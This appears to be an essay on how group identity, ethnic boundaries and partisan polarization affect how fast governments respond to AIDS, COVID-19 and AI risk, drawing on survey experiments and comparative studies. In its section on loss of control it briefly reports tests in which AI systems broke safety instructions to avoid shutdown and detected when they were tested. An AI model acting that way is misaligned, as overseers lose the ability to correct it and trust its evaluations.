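# How group identity and political polarization shape national responses to emerging AI risk

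## Group identity, polarization and the speed of government action

Governments that face the same danger and have the same scientific knowledge of it often act at very different speeds. Political scientists attribute part of the difference to group identity (the groups people feel they belong to) and political polarization (how far apart those groups are). Most of the evidence comes from epidemics, especially AIDS and COVID-19. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case. Government leaders met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 to discuss the safety of the most advanced AI systems, and countries have since differed on how much to regulate them and how soon.

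National responses to AIDS show how much governments can differ in speed. Clark (2012), in *Multilateral, regional, and national determinants of policy adoption*, traced the legal response of 133 countries between 1980 and 1993. Some governments officially recognized the epidemic in 1981, by reporting cases to the World Health Organization (WHO) or making rules for such reporting, while others did so only in 1993. Laws to prevent the spread of AIDS took longer, and by 1993 only 74 of the 133 countries had them.

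Ignorance explains some of this, since nobody knew what caused AIDS in 1981, but it cannot explain much of the later delay. As the political scientist Evan Lieberman pointed out in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, health authorities worked out fairly quickly how people could avoid HIV infection and shared that knowledge widely.

Many factors other than identity can slow a government's response. In Clark's data, rich countries acted before poor ones, and governments were more likely to act once they had reported a first case or as deaths mounted. After the WHO set up a global AIDS programme in 1986, the odds of a country having prevention laws rather than no response were about seven times higher. Clark did not measure ethnic division or party conflict, so the study does not show how much they would add.

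In *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, Hale, Angrist and colleagues recorded the COVID-19 policies of more than 180 countries day by day. Most governments reached a high level of response within the same two weeks or so of March 2020, usually before their tenth death, and perhaps because they were watching each other. Their policies diverged only in the following months, so there are fairly small differences to explain in their first measures and much larger ones in which measures they kept, dropped and brought back.

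### The terms

Group identity is a person's sense of belonging to a party, ethnic group, religion or nation, strong enough to affect judgment. For example, a voter might turn against a vaccine after learning that the other party's president funded it.

An ethnic boundary is a division between ethnic or racial groups that law, institutions and daily practice keep socially and politically important. Official forms can help maintain these boundaries. For example, Lieberman noticed that COVID-19 testing rules in Massachusetts let health workers classify a patient as Black or Hispanic but not as mixed race. In *Boundaries of Contagion*, a comparative study of AIDS policy, Lieberman argues that strong ethnic boundaries weakened government responses to AIDS.

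Issue polarization is disagreement between parties or groups about a policy or a fact. For example, most supporters of one party may want the state to license powerful AI models while most supporters of the other do not. Pollsters often report it as a partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between two parties' supporters on one survey question (60% against 45% is a gap of 15 points). Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters. For example, a parent may mind a child marrying a supporter of the other party even if the two families agree on every policy. Affective polarization can delay a law even when the parties agree on its content, because neither wants to give the other a success.

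An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure that tells followers what their side thinks. A president who goes without a mask at a rally during an epidemic gives such a cue, even without mentioning masks. A frame is a way of describing a problem that makes some causes, victims and remedies stand out. When President Trump called COVID-19 a "Chinese virus", the phrase emphasized the disease's foreign origin and made closing borders look like the natural remedy. The phrase was also an elite cue, and researchers often have trouble separating the effect of the words from the effect of the speaker.

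Policy delay is the time between usable knowledge of a danger and a government measure that addresses it. If a governor learns on 10 March that a virus is spreading in the state and orders people to stay at home on 24 March, the delay is 14 days.

### How to measure a response

That example obscures how hard it is to decide when to start measuring a government's delay. Corder, Mingus and Blinova, in *The timing of COVID-19 shelter in place orders by U.S. governors*, measured the time from the day a state passed one reported case per 100,000 people to the day its governor ordered residents to stay at home. This compares governors in roughly similar situations. By calendar date alone, a state that the virus reached late would look slow even if its governor acted at once.

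AI has no threshold like one case per 100,000 from which to measure delay. An analyst will count years of delay if they think governments had usable knowledge of the danger by 2023, but none if they think the knowledge is still too thin. Any figure for policy delay on AI therefore depends on a judgment about the evidence, and that judgment may itself follow party or national lines.

Measuring a government's response means recording its breadth as well as the date of the first measure. *Ethnicity and the Politics of AIDS* (2011), which reviews Lieberman's book, describes the book's question as why some governments responded both faster and more broadly, though a fast response need not be a broad one. The AIDS Program Effort Index rates ten components of a national programme, including political support, resources, human rights and prevention. Hale and colleagues cover 19 policy areas, such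 as school closures, testing and income support. In most of them, coders place a country on a scale of numbered steps from no measure to the strictest one. They subtract half a step if the rule covers only part of the country, divide by the number of the top step and multiply by 100. A country on step 2 of 3 scores 67 with a national rule and 50 with a regional one. The overall index is the simple average of such scores.

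*Conceptual and methodological challenges to measuring political commitment to respond to HIV* (Fox, Goldberg and colleagues, 2011) divides commitment into what leaders say, what institutions they build and what they spend. Researchers have often judged commitment by what leaders say, crediting President Museveni of Uganda for speaking openly about HIV and faulting President Reagan for his silence. Lieberman prefers to measure spending, arguing that the qualities of individual leaders are too idiosyncratic to compare. Fox and colleagues add that money paid out is better evidence of commitment than money pledged.

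Enforcement is the hardest part of a government's response to observe. Hale and colleagues record the written rules but do not measure how well officials applied them or whether people obeyed. In spring 2020 Britain and France got the same score for their stay-at-home orders, though only French residents had to fill in a form before leaving the house.

Fox and colleagues warn against judging governments' responses by how many people fell ill. HIV infection fell in Zimbabwe, Kenya and Haiti after people changed their behaviour, though none of the three governments stood out for its prevention effort. A government can also do a great deal and still have a bad epidemic.

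A fast response is not always a good one, and whether a government counts as fast can depend on which policies are counted. A state that quickly quarantines people with HIV and treats them by force has, in one sense, shown strong commitment, because it has passed rules, built institutions and spent money. The historian Peter Baldwin, whom Fox and colleagues discuss, treats coercive and voluntary policies as two forms of commitment. Lieberman counts only measures that meet the standards of the WHO and the United Nations AIDS programme, including those on human rights. Similarly, in Clark's data, a country is recorded as having taken no action if its only AIDS laws tried to keep the disease outside its borders.

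With AI the worry about haste is more about wasted or harmful rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed. The forty scientists behind the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) use the same phrase and put more weight on the danger of being late. (Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first group and co-chairs the second, so their agreement counts for somewhat less than it would from separate teams.)

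### The AI risks in dispute

People who argue about "AI risk" are often arguing about different things. At least four kinds of harm are in play.

The first is discrimination. An AI system may treat people worse because of their sex, race or language. This often happens when its makers trained or tested it on too narrow a range of people. The United Nations panel describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

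Job loss is the second, and the evidence so far is mixed. Among American workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen roughly 15% relative to other work, while Danish data show effects close to zero. The United Nations panel interprets this contrast as a sign that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. It also observes that the exposed jobs are unusually likely to be skilled and well paid, which may reverse the usual politics of automation.

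Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Some of it is already common. The panel estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualized fakes. Criminals also use AI in cyberattacks. Developers have added safeguards to some models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

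Loss of control is the most contested of the four kinds of risk. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The evidence comes largely from laboratory tests in which AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and from signs that models can detect when they are being tested. Researchers can only infer how far such behaviour would carry over to a real loss of control. Catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, includes this kind of risk and the worst cases of misuse.

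The choice of which risks to cover in a report affects how the problem is framed. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy and copyright in the 2025 edition of their report but left them out in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. The United Nations panel covered both discrimination and loss of control in one report. A legislator who had read only one of these reports could understand the problem rather differently from one who had read only the other.

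Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is now a policy issue because its abilities have grown faster than the means of checking them. According to the United Nations panel, in spring 2026 advanced models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and the developers restricted access to the models. When the panel released its findings on 1 July, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). Governments were due to meet in Geneva the following week for the first United Nations dialogue on governing AI.

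### Three dangers side by side

Most of what researchers know about identity and policy delay concerns AIDS and COVID-19, so it matters in which respects AI resembles them.

| | AIDS | COVID-19 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who people think bears the harm | At first gay men, later particular ethnic, regional or national groups | At first people from abroad; later, in the United States, Black Americans | Women and minorities (discrimination), office workers (job loss), potentially anyone (misuse, loss of control) |
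| How soon anyone can count the harm | Years after infection | Days to weeks | Already for fake images and some jobs; for loss of control, perhaps only afterwards |
| How far experts agree | Broadly, once they knew how HIV spreads | Broadly on how to avoid infection, less on which restrictions were worth the cost | On rapid progress; much less on job losses or the likelihood of losing control |
| Whose behaviour must change | Individuals, in private life | Nearly everyone, every day | A few companies first, then users |
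| Whether one country can act alone | Largely, within its borders | Partly, since travellers bring the virus back | Largely on discrimination and jobs; on frontier AI, mainly the countries where developers work |

The top row records beliefs about who is at risk, which can be badly wrong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic there was a rumour that the disease was sparing Black Americans, but within weeks news reports described high rates of illness and death among them. Lieberman stresses that no scientific evidence showed that they were biologically more susceptible. The more likely reasons were poor underlying health, jobs that exposed them to the virus and mistrust of health campaigns.

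The United Nations panel cites a large survey of forecasts about the American economy, in which most of the disagreement remained even when the forecasters assumed the same pace of AI progress. They disagreed about how labour markets would absorb the technology. So experts who publicly disagree about jobs may still agree about what AI will be able to do.

The last two rows depend on how few organizations build these systems. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 such models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. Most governments therefore have no domestic frontier developer to regulate and rely on systems they cannot inspect. Even the United States and China lose much of their control once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies.

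## How people judge an unfamiliar risk by their group's position

Most voters cannot inspect a frontier AI model, and few will read a technical report about one, but they form opinions anyway. In December 2006, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed about 1,500 Americans on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Although 81% had heard little or nothing about it, 89% gave a view on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Respondents had read only a two-sentence description, and the researchers had told them to skip any question they were unsure about.

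The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people take their political views from elites in government and the media instead of working through each issue. According to *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration, later research found that cues from these elites influence people most when an issue is complex, when people know little about it, or when the cues fit what they already believe. Researchers have also linked such cues to distrust of scientists during COVID-19.

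AI is complex, and most people know little about it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. Only 24% picked the right answer, prediction, from three options, fewer than the third expected from random guessing.

Suppose a voter who has never thought about licensing AI models hears the governor, a member of the same party, call licensing a gift to the biggest companies. The voter has no competing view, so they adopt the governor's. When a neighbour from the other party later praises licensing, the voter defends the governor's view as their own. New cues can also overturn an existing opinion. *Preempting polarization* cites research in which people came to oppose a position they had previously backed, after the topic became politicized.

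### Why people follow their group

The simplest explanation is that people follow leaders they trust as a shortcut. If so, party cues should matter less when people can judge a policy for themselves. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* (Chong and Mullinix, 2019) found in a survey experiment that cues did have less influence on opinions about policies that people could readily classify as liberal or conservative. Many AI rules are hard to classify this way, so cues may matter more for them.

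The effect of a message can depend on who delivers it as well as what it says. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) played people speeches by Presidents Obama and Trump, some favourable to immigrants and some hostile. Other participants heard an actor read the same texts. In some conditions, hearing the president changed beliefs more than hearing the actor did.

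Another explanation is identity-protective reasoning, in which people look for grounds to believe whatever keeps them in good standing with their group. One voter's opinion about AI has almost no effect on policy, but the voter may lose friends over it. People who reason this way find fault with evidence against their group's view as well as deferring to leaders, so giving everyone more information may widen the disagreement between groups.

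Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested that prediction in the nanotechnology study, which also led to the *Nature Nanotechnology* article *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). They gave a further 350 people two extra paragraphs, one on benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and one on risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. They used thirty questions about values to classify all the participants as individualists or communitarians, and as favouring hierarchy or equality. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, with a higher score meaning that the benefits outweighed the risks.

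The information made almost no difference on average, with a mean score of 2.65 among people who read it and 2.66 among those who did not. But individualists who read it scored 0.11 higher than those who did not, and communitarians scored 0.16 lower. The two groups roughly agreed unless they had read the information. Braman and colleagues mention finding similar divisions over global warming and over mandatory vaccination of schoolgirls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer.

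These are small shifts on a four-point scale. The divergence between supporters of hierarchy and supporters of equality was significant only at the 10% level, even though the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction. Republicans and Democrats did not diverge significantly. More importantly, nobody told the participants what their own group thought of nanotechnology. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people interpret the same facts according to their values, but weak evidence that they do so to protect their standing.

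People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this idea in four studies. In one, Republicans and Democrats read a statement about global warming with a proposed solution. The science news site IFLScience reported that only 22% of Republicans accepted the scientists' estimate of warming when the solution was taxes or government regulation, compared with 55% when it was new free-market technology. Liberals can react similarly, as supporters of gun control did in the study on crime.

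Campbell told VICE News that the effect is "about ideology not about party membership". If so, it differs from both the shortcut and identity protection, because people who dislike regulation would doubt the problem even if they belonged to no party. The climate result does not quite prove this, because Americans already associated climate regulation with Democrats by 2014, and naming it as the solution may also have reminded Republicans which side they were on.

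If solution aversion applies to AI, whether people believe a warning depends partly on which remedy they hear about first. Someone who distrusts federal agencies may doubt a warning that AI could help a novice build a biological weapon when the warning comes with a plan for a new agency, but might accept it if it came with a plan to make developers pay for the damage they cause.

### The case that people are being reasonable

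Following a trusted source is often sensible, but it can divide people who reason correctly. Suppose two voters each think it 50% likely that a new AI model is dangerous. The first voter's party leader says it is dangerous, and the second voter's says it is not. Each voter considers their own leader twice as likely to be right as wrong, and ignores the other. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the first voter's odds that the model is dangerous move from even to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the second voter's move to 1 to 2, or 33%. Any error lies in their choice of whom to trust, and people who cannot test a model themselves have to rely on someone else's judgment.

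If people update in this way, they should also move towards a leader of the other party when they have some reason to believe that leader. In experiments by Anthony Fowler and William Howell, partisans changed their policy beliefs in response to leaders of both parties. Hertz (2021), who ran a replication and extension, considered the findings well supported but hard to reconcile with previous research.

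Other experiments show people reacting against the other party's position. Ma and Miles (2025) described a hypothetical free trade agreement to Americans and varied which party supported it. Approval fell when a respondent's own party opposed the deal, and also when the opposing party supported it. Even the second reaction could be reasonable, since a voter may take the other party's support as a sign that the deal serves other people's interests. A change in support after a party cue is therefore poor evidence of bias on its own. How people treat the arguments they are given is better evidence.

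Party cues may also be weaker outside experiments. Rasmus Skytte tested them as they appear in real news stories, and most people barely changed their policy views, according to PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*. Earlier experiments used invented texts and often found strong effects. Real stories usually say more about the policy itself, so readers need party cues less.

### Experiments on AI

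The most direct test for AI would be to describe a proposed rule, tell some people that Democrats support it and others that Republicans do, and compare their support. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are similar, but none of them told people which party supported an AI rule.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried over three rounds of conversation to talk each of 2,144 Americans out of a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, next to a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

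Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning and by 0.86 points with it, so the warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who reversed their view completely was 34% without the warning and 22% with it. The warning also reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy, by 0.24 standard deviations.

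People who saw the warning wrote more and argued more. This fits identity protection better than the shortcut, because someone using a shortcut would be more likely to stop listening to a source they distrust. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison found no clear sign that the effect was larger among strong partisans or among people who particularly distrusted the other party. The effect also persisted whether or not the mistaken belief matched the participant's own party's position. If people were defending their party, the effect should have varied with these factors, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

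Battiston and colleagues tested political messages about AI that carried no party label. In late 2024 they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three fictitious political statements or none. The pessimistic statement predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, the optimistic one predicted growth and promised to promote AI, and the balanced one combined the two. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0 and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

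The statements also brought people's opinions closer together. People who initially favoured the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, while those who initially opposed it responded more to the optimistic one. Kahan's team had found the opposite with nanotechnology. The statements had no party labels, which may explain the difference, but the experiment had no labelled version for comparison. Two of the three statements were also one-sided, which leaves less room for selective reading than paragraphs for and against.

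About 43% of participants said they would sign an online petition on AI and automation, but only about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign, so politicians may not gain active supporters by talking about AI.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Americans discussed issues such as tariffs with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The conversations reduced affective polarization by changing how participants felt about the other party, but they did not change participants' positions on the issues, so issue polarization stayed the same.

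Ordinary surveys cannot show whether people take their views on AI from their party's leaders. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that supporters of the Green Party in Germany and of the Democrats in the United States were the most likely to want AI companies to moderate what their systems produce, for example to make it safer or less biased. Leaders of these parties talk about AI in similar terms. The leaders may have persuaded their supporters or followed them, or both may be applying values they already shared.

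*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) is a Villanova University trial that varies which group identity people have in mind when they think about AI. Wang registered it in August 2026 and planned to collect data until 1 November. Under the plan, 600 to 800 participants would say what consequences they expect from AI. A computer would then assign each of them to reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural one, or neither. Everyone would divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different economic and social consequences, and give their views on policies about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The registry entry, last updated on 6 September, contains no results.

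The trial can detect only large differences in how the reflection affects the two identity groups, which is one of its main questions. With 600 participants, each of the three arms has 200 people, so a comparison of two arms has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. To test whether that difference is larger in one identity group than in the other, Wang must compare four sets of about 100 people. This doubles the statistical noise and raises the smallest detectable effect to 0.56 standard deviations, or 0.49 with 800 participants. The fairly heavy-handed warning about ChatGPT's bias reduced persuasion by only about 0.24 standard deviations. The trial would probably miss a difference that small between the groups, so a null result would not show that identity is unimportant.

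### Experts form camps too

Experts know far more about AI than voters do, but they have divided into camps too. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers working on the dangers of AI criticized the letter for dwelling on speculative risks while companies were already causing harm.

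*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) described the stereotypes that the "Ethics" and "Alignment" camps had of each other. In the caricature, the Ethics camp cares about discrimination, inequality and the treatment of workers, while the Alignment camp cares about human extinction. Critics in the Ethics camp called their opponents an elite and homogeneous group whose warnings helped AI companies avoid regulation. People in the Alignment camp complained that their critics answered them with insults instead of arguments.

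Differences in beliefs and values can explain some of the disagreement without group loyalty. Alignment researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while Ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Alignment researchers want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Yet Bristow and colleagues found that both camps distrust the companies, want strong regulation and support many of the same proposals. The hostility between them seems greater than their policy differences would explain, as in affective polarization between political parties. The paper withholds some of its references to protect individuals, so it is hard to judge how typical the harshest remarks were.

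AI safety and AI ethics researchers still mostly work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to label 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 as safety or ethics. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Chains of up to five co-authorships linked only 16.9% of pairs of researchers from opposite camps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

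This is good evidence of separation but not of hostility, since researchers with different methods and training would write few papers together even if they admired each other's work. The headline figure also overstates the separation, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both camps. Roytburg and Miller emphasize that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network, since the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels.

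The quarrel continued in 2026. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes debates about present harm and future risk that "circle endlessly". In April, AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, published Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), which argues that AI executives promoted fears of extinction to distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes. The evidence is mostly that executives began to issue such warnings in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Judging a warning by who gives it is the same shortcut that voters use, and even if these warnings did serve the companies' interests, that would not show whether they were true.

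*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. Official reports on AI risk differ on this, as the previous section described.

Bristow and colleagues worried that political parties would each adopt one of the camps, which could deadlock regulation. In the 2024 version of their paper, they judged that this had not fully happened, because the left and the right each included people who took uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismissed it. They proposed, among other things, that more experts act as "surprising validators", who publicly agree with the other camp or disagree with their own. This approach would use elite cues to narrow the division, although the experiment with partisan chatbots suggests that it may improve people's feelings about the other side more readily than it changes their positions.

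## How ethnic and racial divisions slow the response to an epidemic

People can judge a danger by their ethnic group's position as well as by their party's. In the early years of AIDS, officials in many countries repeated that HIV "knows no boundaries", but leaders and ordinary people kept describing it as some other group's disease. Evan Lieberman gives examples in SSRC's *States, societies, and Covid-19 in comparative perspective*. Some Indians called AIDS "Mumbai" disease or a problem of particular castes. Muslims in northern Nigeria said it was a problem for Christians in the south. For a time, black and white South Africans each called it the other group's disease.

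### Lieberman's theory

Lieberman argues that beliefs like these delayed government action and did the most damage where ethnic boundaries were already strong. *Boundary institutions and HIV/AIDS policy in Brazil and South Africa* (Gauri and Lieberman, 2006) uses the term "boundary institutions" for the rules and practices that maintain those boundaries, such as a law that assigns everyone a race. In Lieberman's account, people in a country with such institutions interpret news about a disease in terms of which group it affects. One group may really have more infections for a while, and members of the other groups conclude that they are safe.

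Stigma makes this worse. HIV spreads mainly through sex and shared needles, and ethnic insults are often about morals and hygiene, so a high infection rate looks like a disgrace to the whole group. Groups with lower rates blame the others. Leaders of a group with a higher rate may deny the danger to protect the group's reputation. If the less infected groups feel safe while the more infected feel ashamed, few people demand action, and the government puts off spending on prevention and treatment.

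Suppose a country has two equally populous regions, and 2% of northerners and 4% of southerners have HIV. The northerners' risk is lower but still serious. In Lieberman's account, northern legislators would see no reason to pay for a southern problem, while southern legislators would dispute the figures. If people paid no attention to region, everyone would see a national rate of 3% and might agree to fund a national programme.

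The theory is about boundaries that institutions maintain, and Lieberman says explicitly that diversity in itself did not harm AIDS policy. Lieberman and Singh (2012) argue that when a state builds ethnic categories into its institutions, people's ethnic identity comes to matter more, even if the state meant to include minorities or had no strategy at all. Other researchers have linked diversity directly to poor public services, but Prerna Singh and Mattias vom Hau criticize that work for ignoring history (Comparative Politics Newsletter, 2017). Another article in the same issue, on the German territories that Poland acquired after the Second World War, points out that informal cooperation in homogeneous communities can limit competition and breed corruption once the state is strong enough to provide services itself.

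### Brazil and South Africa

Brazil and South Africa had different boundary institutions. Under apartheid, South African law classified every resident by race and kept the races in separate neighbourhoods, schools and hospitals. Brazil had plenty of racism but no comparable laws in the twentieth century, and many Brazilians moved between racial categories. The two countries might otherwise have been expected to respond similarly to AIDS, since both are large and very unequal, with long histories of racial discrimination.

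News reports cited by Gauri and Lieberman give some idea of how white South Africans discussed AIDS in the last years of apartheid. In 1987 the Associated Press reported the view of a leading member of the white government under the headline "Botha: Terrorists Bring AIDS to South Africa". In 1988 another agency reported that a resort had given AIDS as a reason to keep black people out. According to Lieberman, a strong sense of solidarity across racial lines helped Brazilians see AIDS as a shared threat, and their government responded more effectively.

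Brazil's HIV programme seems to have worked. In 1990 the World Bank predicted that 1.2 million Brazilians would have HIV within ten years, but Berkman (2005) describes a clear trend towards a stable epidemic, even though the disease had spread well beyond the people it first affected. There were 23.5 male cases for every female case in 1985 and only 1.7 in 2002, and a growing share of patients had little education.

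Money is the main alternative explanation for Brazil's success. In 1992 the World Bank and the Brazilian government agreed on a $250 million package to create a new national AIDS programme. The anthropologist João Biehl describes in *The Activist State* how activists, politicians, economists and scientists then built an organization that distributed condoms, offered HIV tests and encouraged people to change their behaviour. Brazil's racial boundaries were presumably about as weak in 1986, when a New York Times headline read "Brazil Called Lax in AIDS Treatment", so they do not explain why a strong programme began when it did, though they may have helped make it possible.

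The political scientist Eduardo Gómez made a similar objection in a 2011 symposium on Lieberman's book, *Boundaries of Contagion*. Lieberman had argued that Brazil's aggressive policies came before the presidencies of Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, so the presidents could not have caused them. Gómez replied that Brazil had no aggressive programme before Cardoso and the World Bank's loans. But Cardoso only became president in 1995, so the timing supports Gómez's point about the loans better than his point about presidential leadership.

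South Africa's response was worst after apartheid had ended. Thabo Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and the government resisted supplying antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus from multiplying. Some patients took vitamins or garlic instead and died. The Treatment Action Campaign, a group of AIDS activists, eventually forced the government to change its policy through the courts. Political scientist Joshua Busby recounts this in Duck of Minerva's *Part II on the AIDS Crisis and Learning from History* (2012), drawing on a book by Nathan Geffen, a member of the group.

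Busby cites at least two studies estimating that a different policy could have prevented more than 330,000 deaths. These estimates depend on how quickly another government could have supplied the drugs, but even half as many deaths would make this one of the deadliest policy delays on record.

Mbeki's AIDS denial fits part of Lieberman's theory. Whites had long portrayed black South Africans as diseased, so a black leader who wanted to protect the group from shame had a motive to dispute the science. Appeals to African nationalism helped Mbeki and his allies hold off their critics for several years.

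Macartan Humphreys, another contributor to the symposium *Ethnicity and the Politics of AIDS*, still found South Africa puzzling. Most South Africans with HIV were black, and after 1994 black South Africans were a large majority of voters and controlled the government, so no other ethnic group could refuse them help. Lieberman can answer that shame, rather than indifference, caused the delay under Mbeki. But a theory is hard to prove wrong if it attributes inaction to indifference when the less affected group governs and to shame when the more affected group does.

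Busby finds Mbeki's own leadership a more convincing explanation. The African National Congress (ANC), which had led the struggle against apartheid, had the support of about two-thirds of voters, and its president could impose his personal views on the party. Uganda's President Museveni had similar freedom and acted aggressively against AIDS. Lieberman distrusts such explanations because a leader's commitment and a government's policy are "so close that they are almost indistinguishable". If we infer commitment from policy, we cannot use it to explain policy. Busby responds by looking at how much power a country's institutions give to one person, which researchers can observe before the policy exists.

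The timing supports Busby here. Under President Jacob Zuma, who took office in 2009, the government extended treatment and dropped the denial. South Africa's ethnic boundaries can hardly have weakened much in so short a time, so they cannot explain why the denial ended, though they might explain why some South Africans were receptive to it.

The doctoral dissertation *Understanding State Responses to the HIV/AIDS Crisis in Sub-Saharan Africa* compares 29 countries, with a case study of Botswana, and concludes that political competition and an active civil society led governments to do more. This fits South Africa fairly well, since the ANC faced little competition and it took an activist group to change the policy. A second doctoral dissertation, *Germs and Governments*, gives Lieberman some independent support. It finds that democracies developed AIDS policies more slowly and spent less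 on them when voters were ethnically polarized, lacked information or did not trust politicians to keep their promises.

### India

Lieberman developed the theory from Brazil and South Africa, so a fair test required another country. Under the theory, India's strong caste divisions should have slowed its response, and Lieberman judged that the response was weak and late.

This test is fairly easy to pass because many poor countries responded weakly to AIDS, so the prediction had a good chance of coming true even if the theory was false. India also had other reasons to respond slowly. Fewer than 1% of Indian adults had HIV, compared with well over 10% in South Africa, and governments generally acted later where fewer people were dying. Indian officials had many other diseases to deal with too.

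Another possible reason is federalism. Gómez has separately studied how large democratic federations can overcome the problems that decentralization creates for AIDS policy. A national government may announce a programme that state governments lack the money or will to carry out. But Brazil is also a federation, so federalism alone does not prevent a strong response.

Lieberman also compared Indian states, which removes some of these difficulties because the states share a constitution, a national government and foreign donors. They still differ in wealth, administrative capacity and infection rates. The comparison supports the theory only to the extent that states with strong ethnic boundaries did less about the epidemic than equally rich and affected states with weak ones.

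### The evidence across countries

Lieberman's statistical analysis of more than seventy developing countries found weaker AIDS policies where ethnic and racial boundaries were stronger. Nicoli Nattrass, an economist at the University of Cape Town, tested the idea separately in *Cultural obstacles to the rollout of antiretrovirals* (2009), using Lieberman's measure of boundaries alongside others. She wanted to explain differences in treatment coverage, the number of people taking antiretroviral drugs as a percentage of those who needed them. In December 2006, coverage was about a third overall but varied greatly between countries.

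Nattrass began with ethnic fractionalization, a measure of diversity equal to the probability that two people picked at random belong to different ethnic groups. A country split equally between two groups scores 0.5, whether the groups intermarry freely or the law keeps them in separate schools. Lieberman's ethnic boundary index instead measures how far institutions maintain the divisions between groups.

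The table gives the main results. Estimates marked "ns" are not statistically significant at the 5% level, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

| | Ethnic diversity alone | With language diversity | With other controls | With boundary index instead of ethnic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic fractionalization | −0.18 | +0.14 (ns) | −0.11 (ns) | |
| Language fractionalization | | −0.49 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
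| Ethnic boundary index | | | | −0.23 |
| Focus country of the US AIDS programme | | | +0.51 | +0.73 |
| Share of variation explained | 3% | 17% | 62% | 69% |
| Countries | 77 | 77 | 77 | 67 |

The units are standard deviations, which measure how far countries typically lie from the average. The −0.18 means that a country one standard deviation more ethnically diverse than another has predicted coverage 0.18 standard deviations lower. Nattrass used the logarithm of coverage, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as much as a rise from 20% to 40%. If one standard deviation on this scale meant treating 2.7 times as large a share of patients, a coefficient of −0.23 would mean coverage of about 24% instead of 30%.

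Ethnic diversity explained very little by itself, and its estimated effect was no longer distinguishable from zero once Nattrass accounted for language diversity. Countries with many ethnic groups tend to have many languages, and Nattrass suggests that language diversity matters because it makes treatment harder to explain. A clinic that serves speakers of five languages needs instructions in all five and staff who can answer questions in each.

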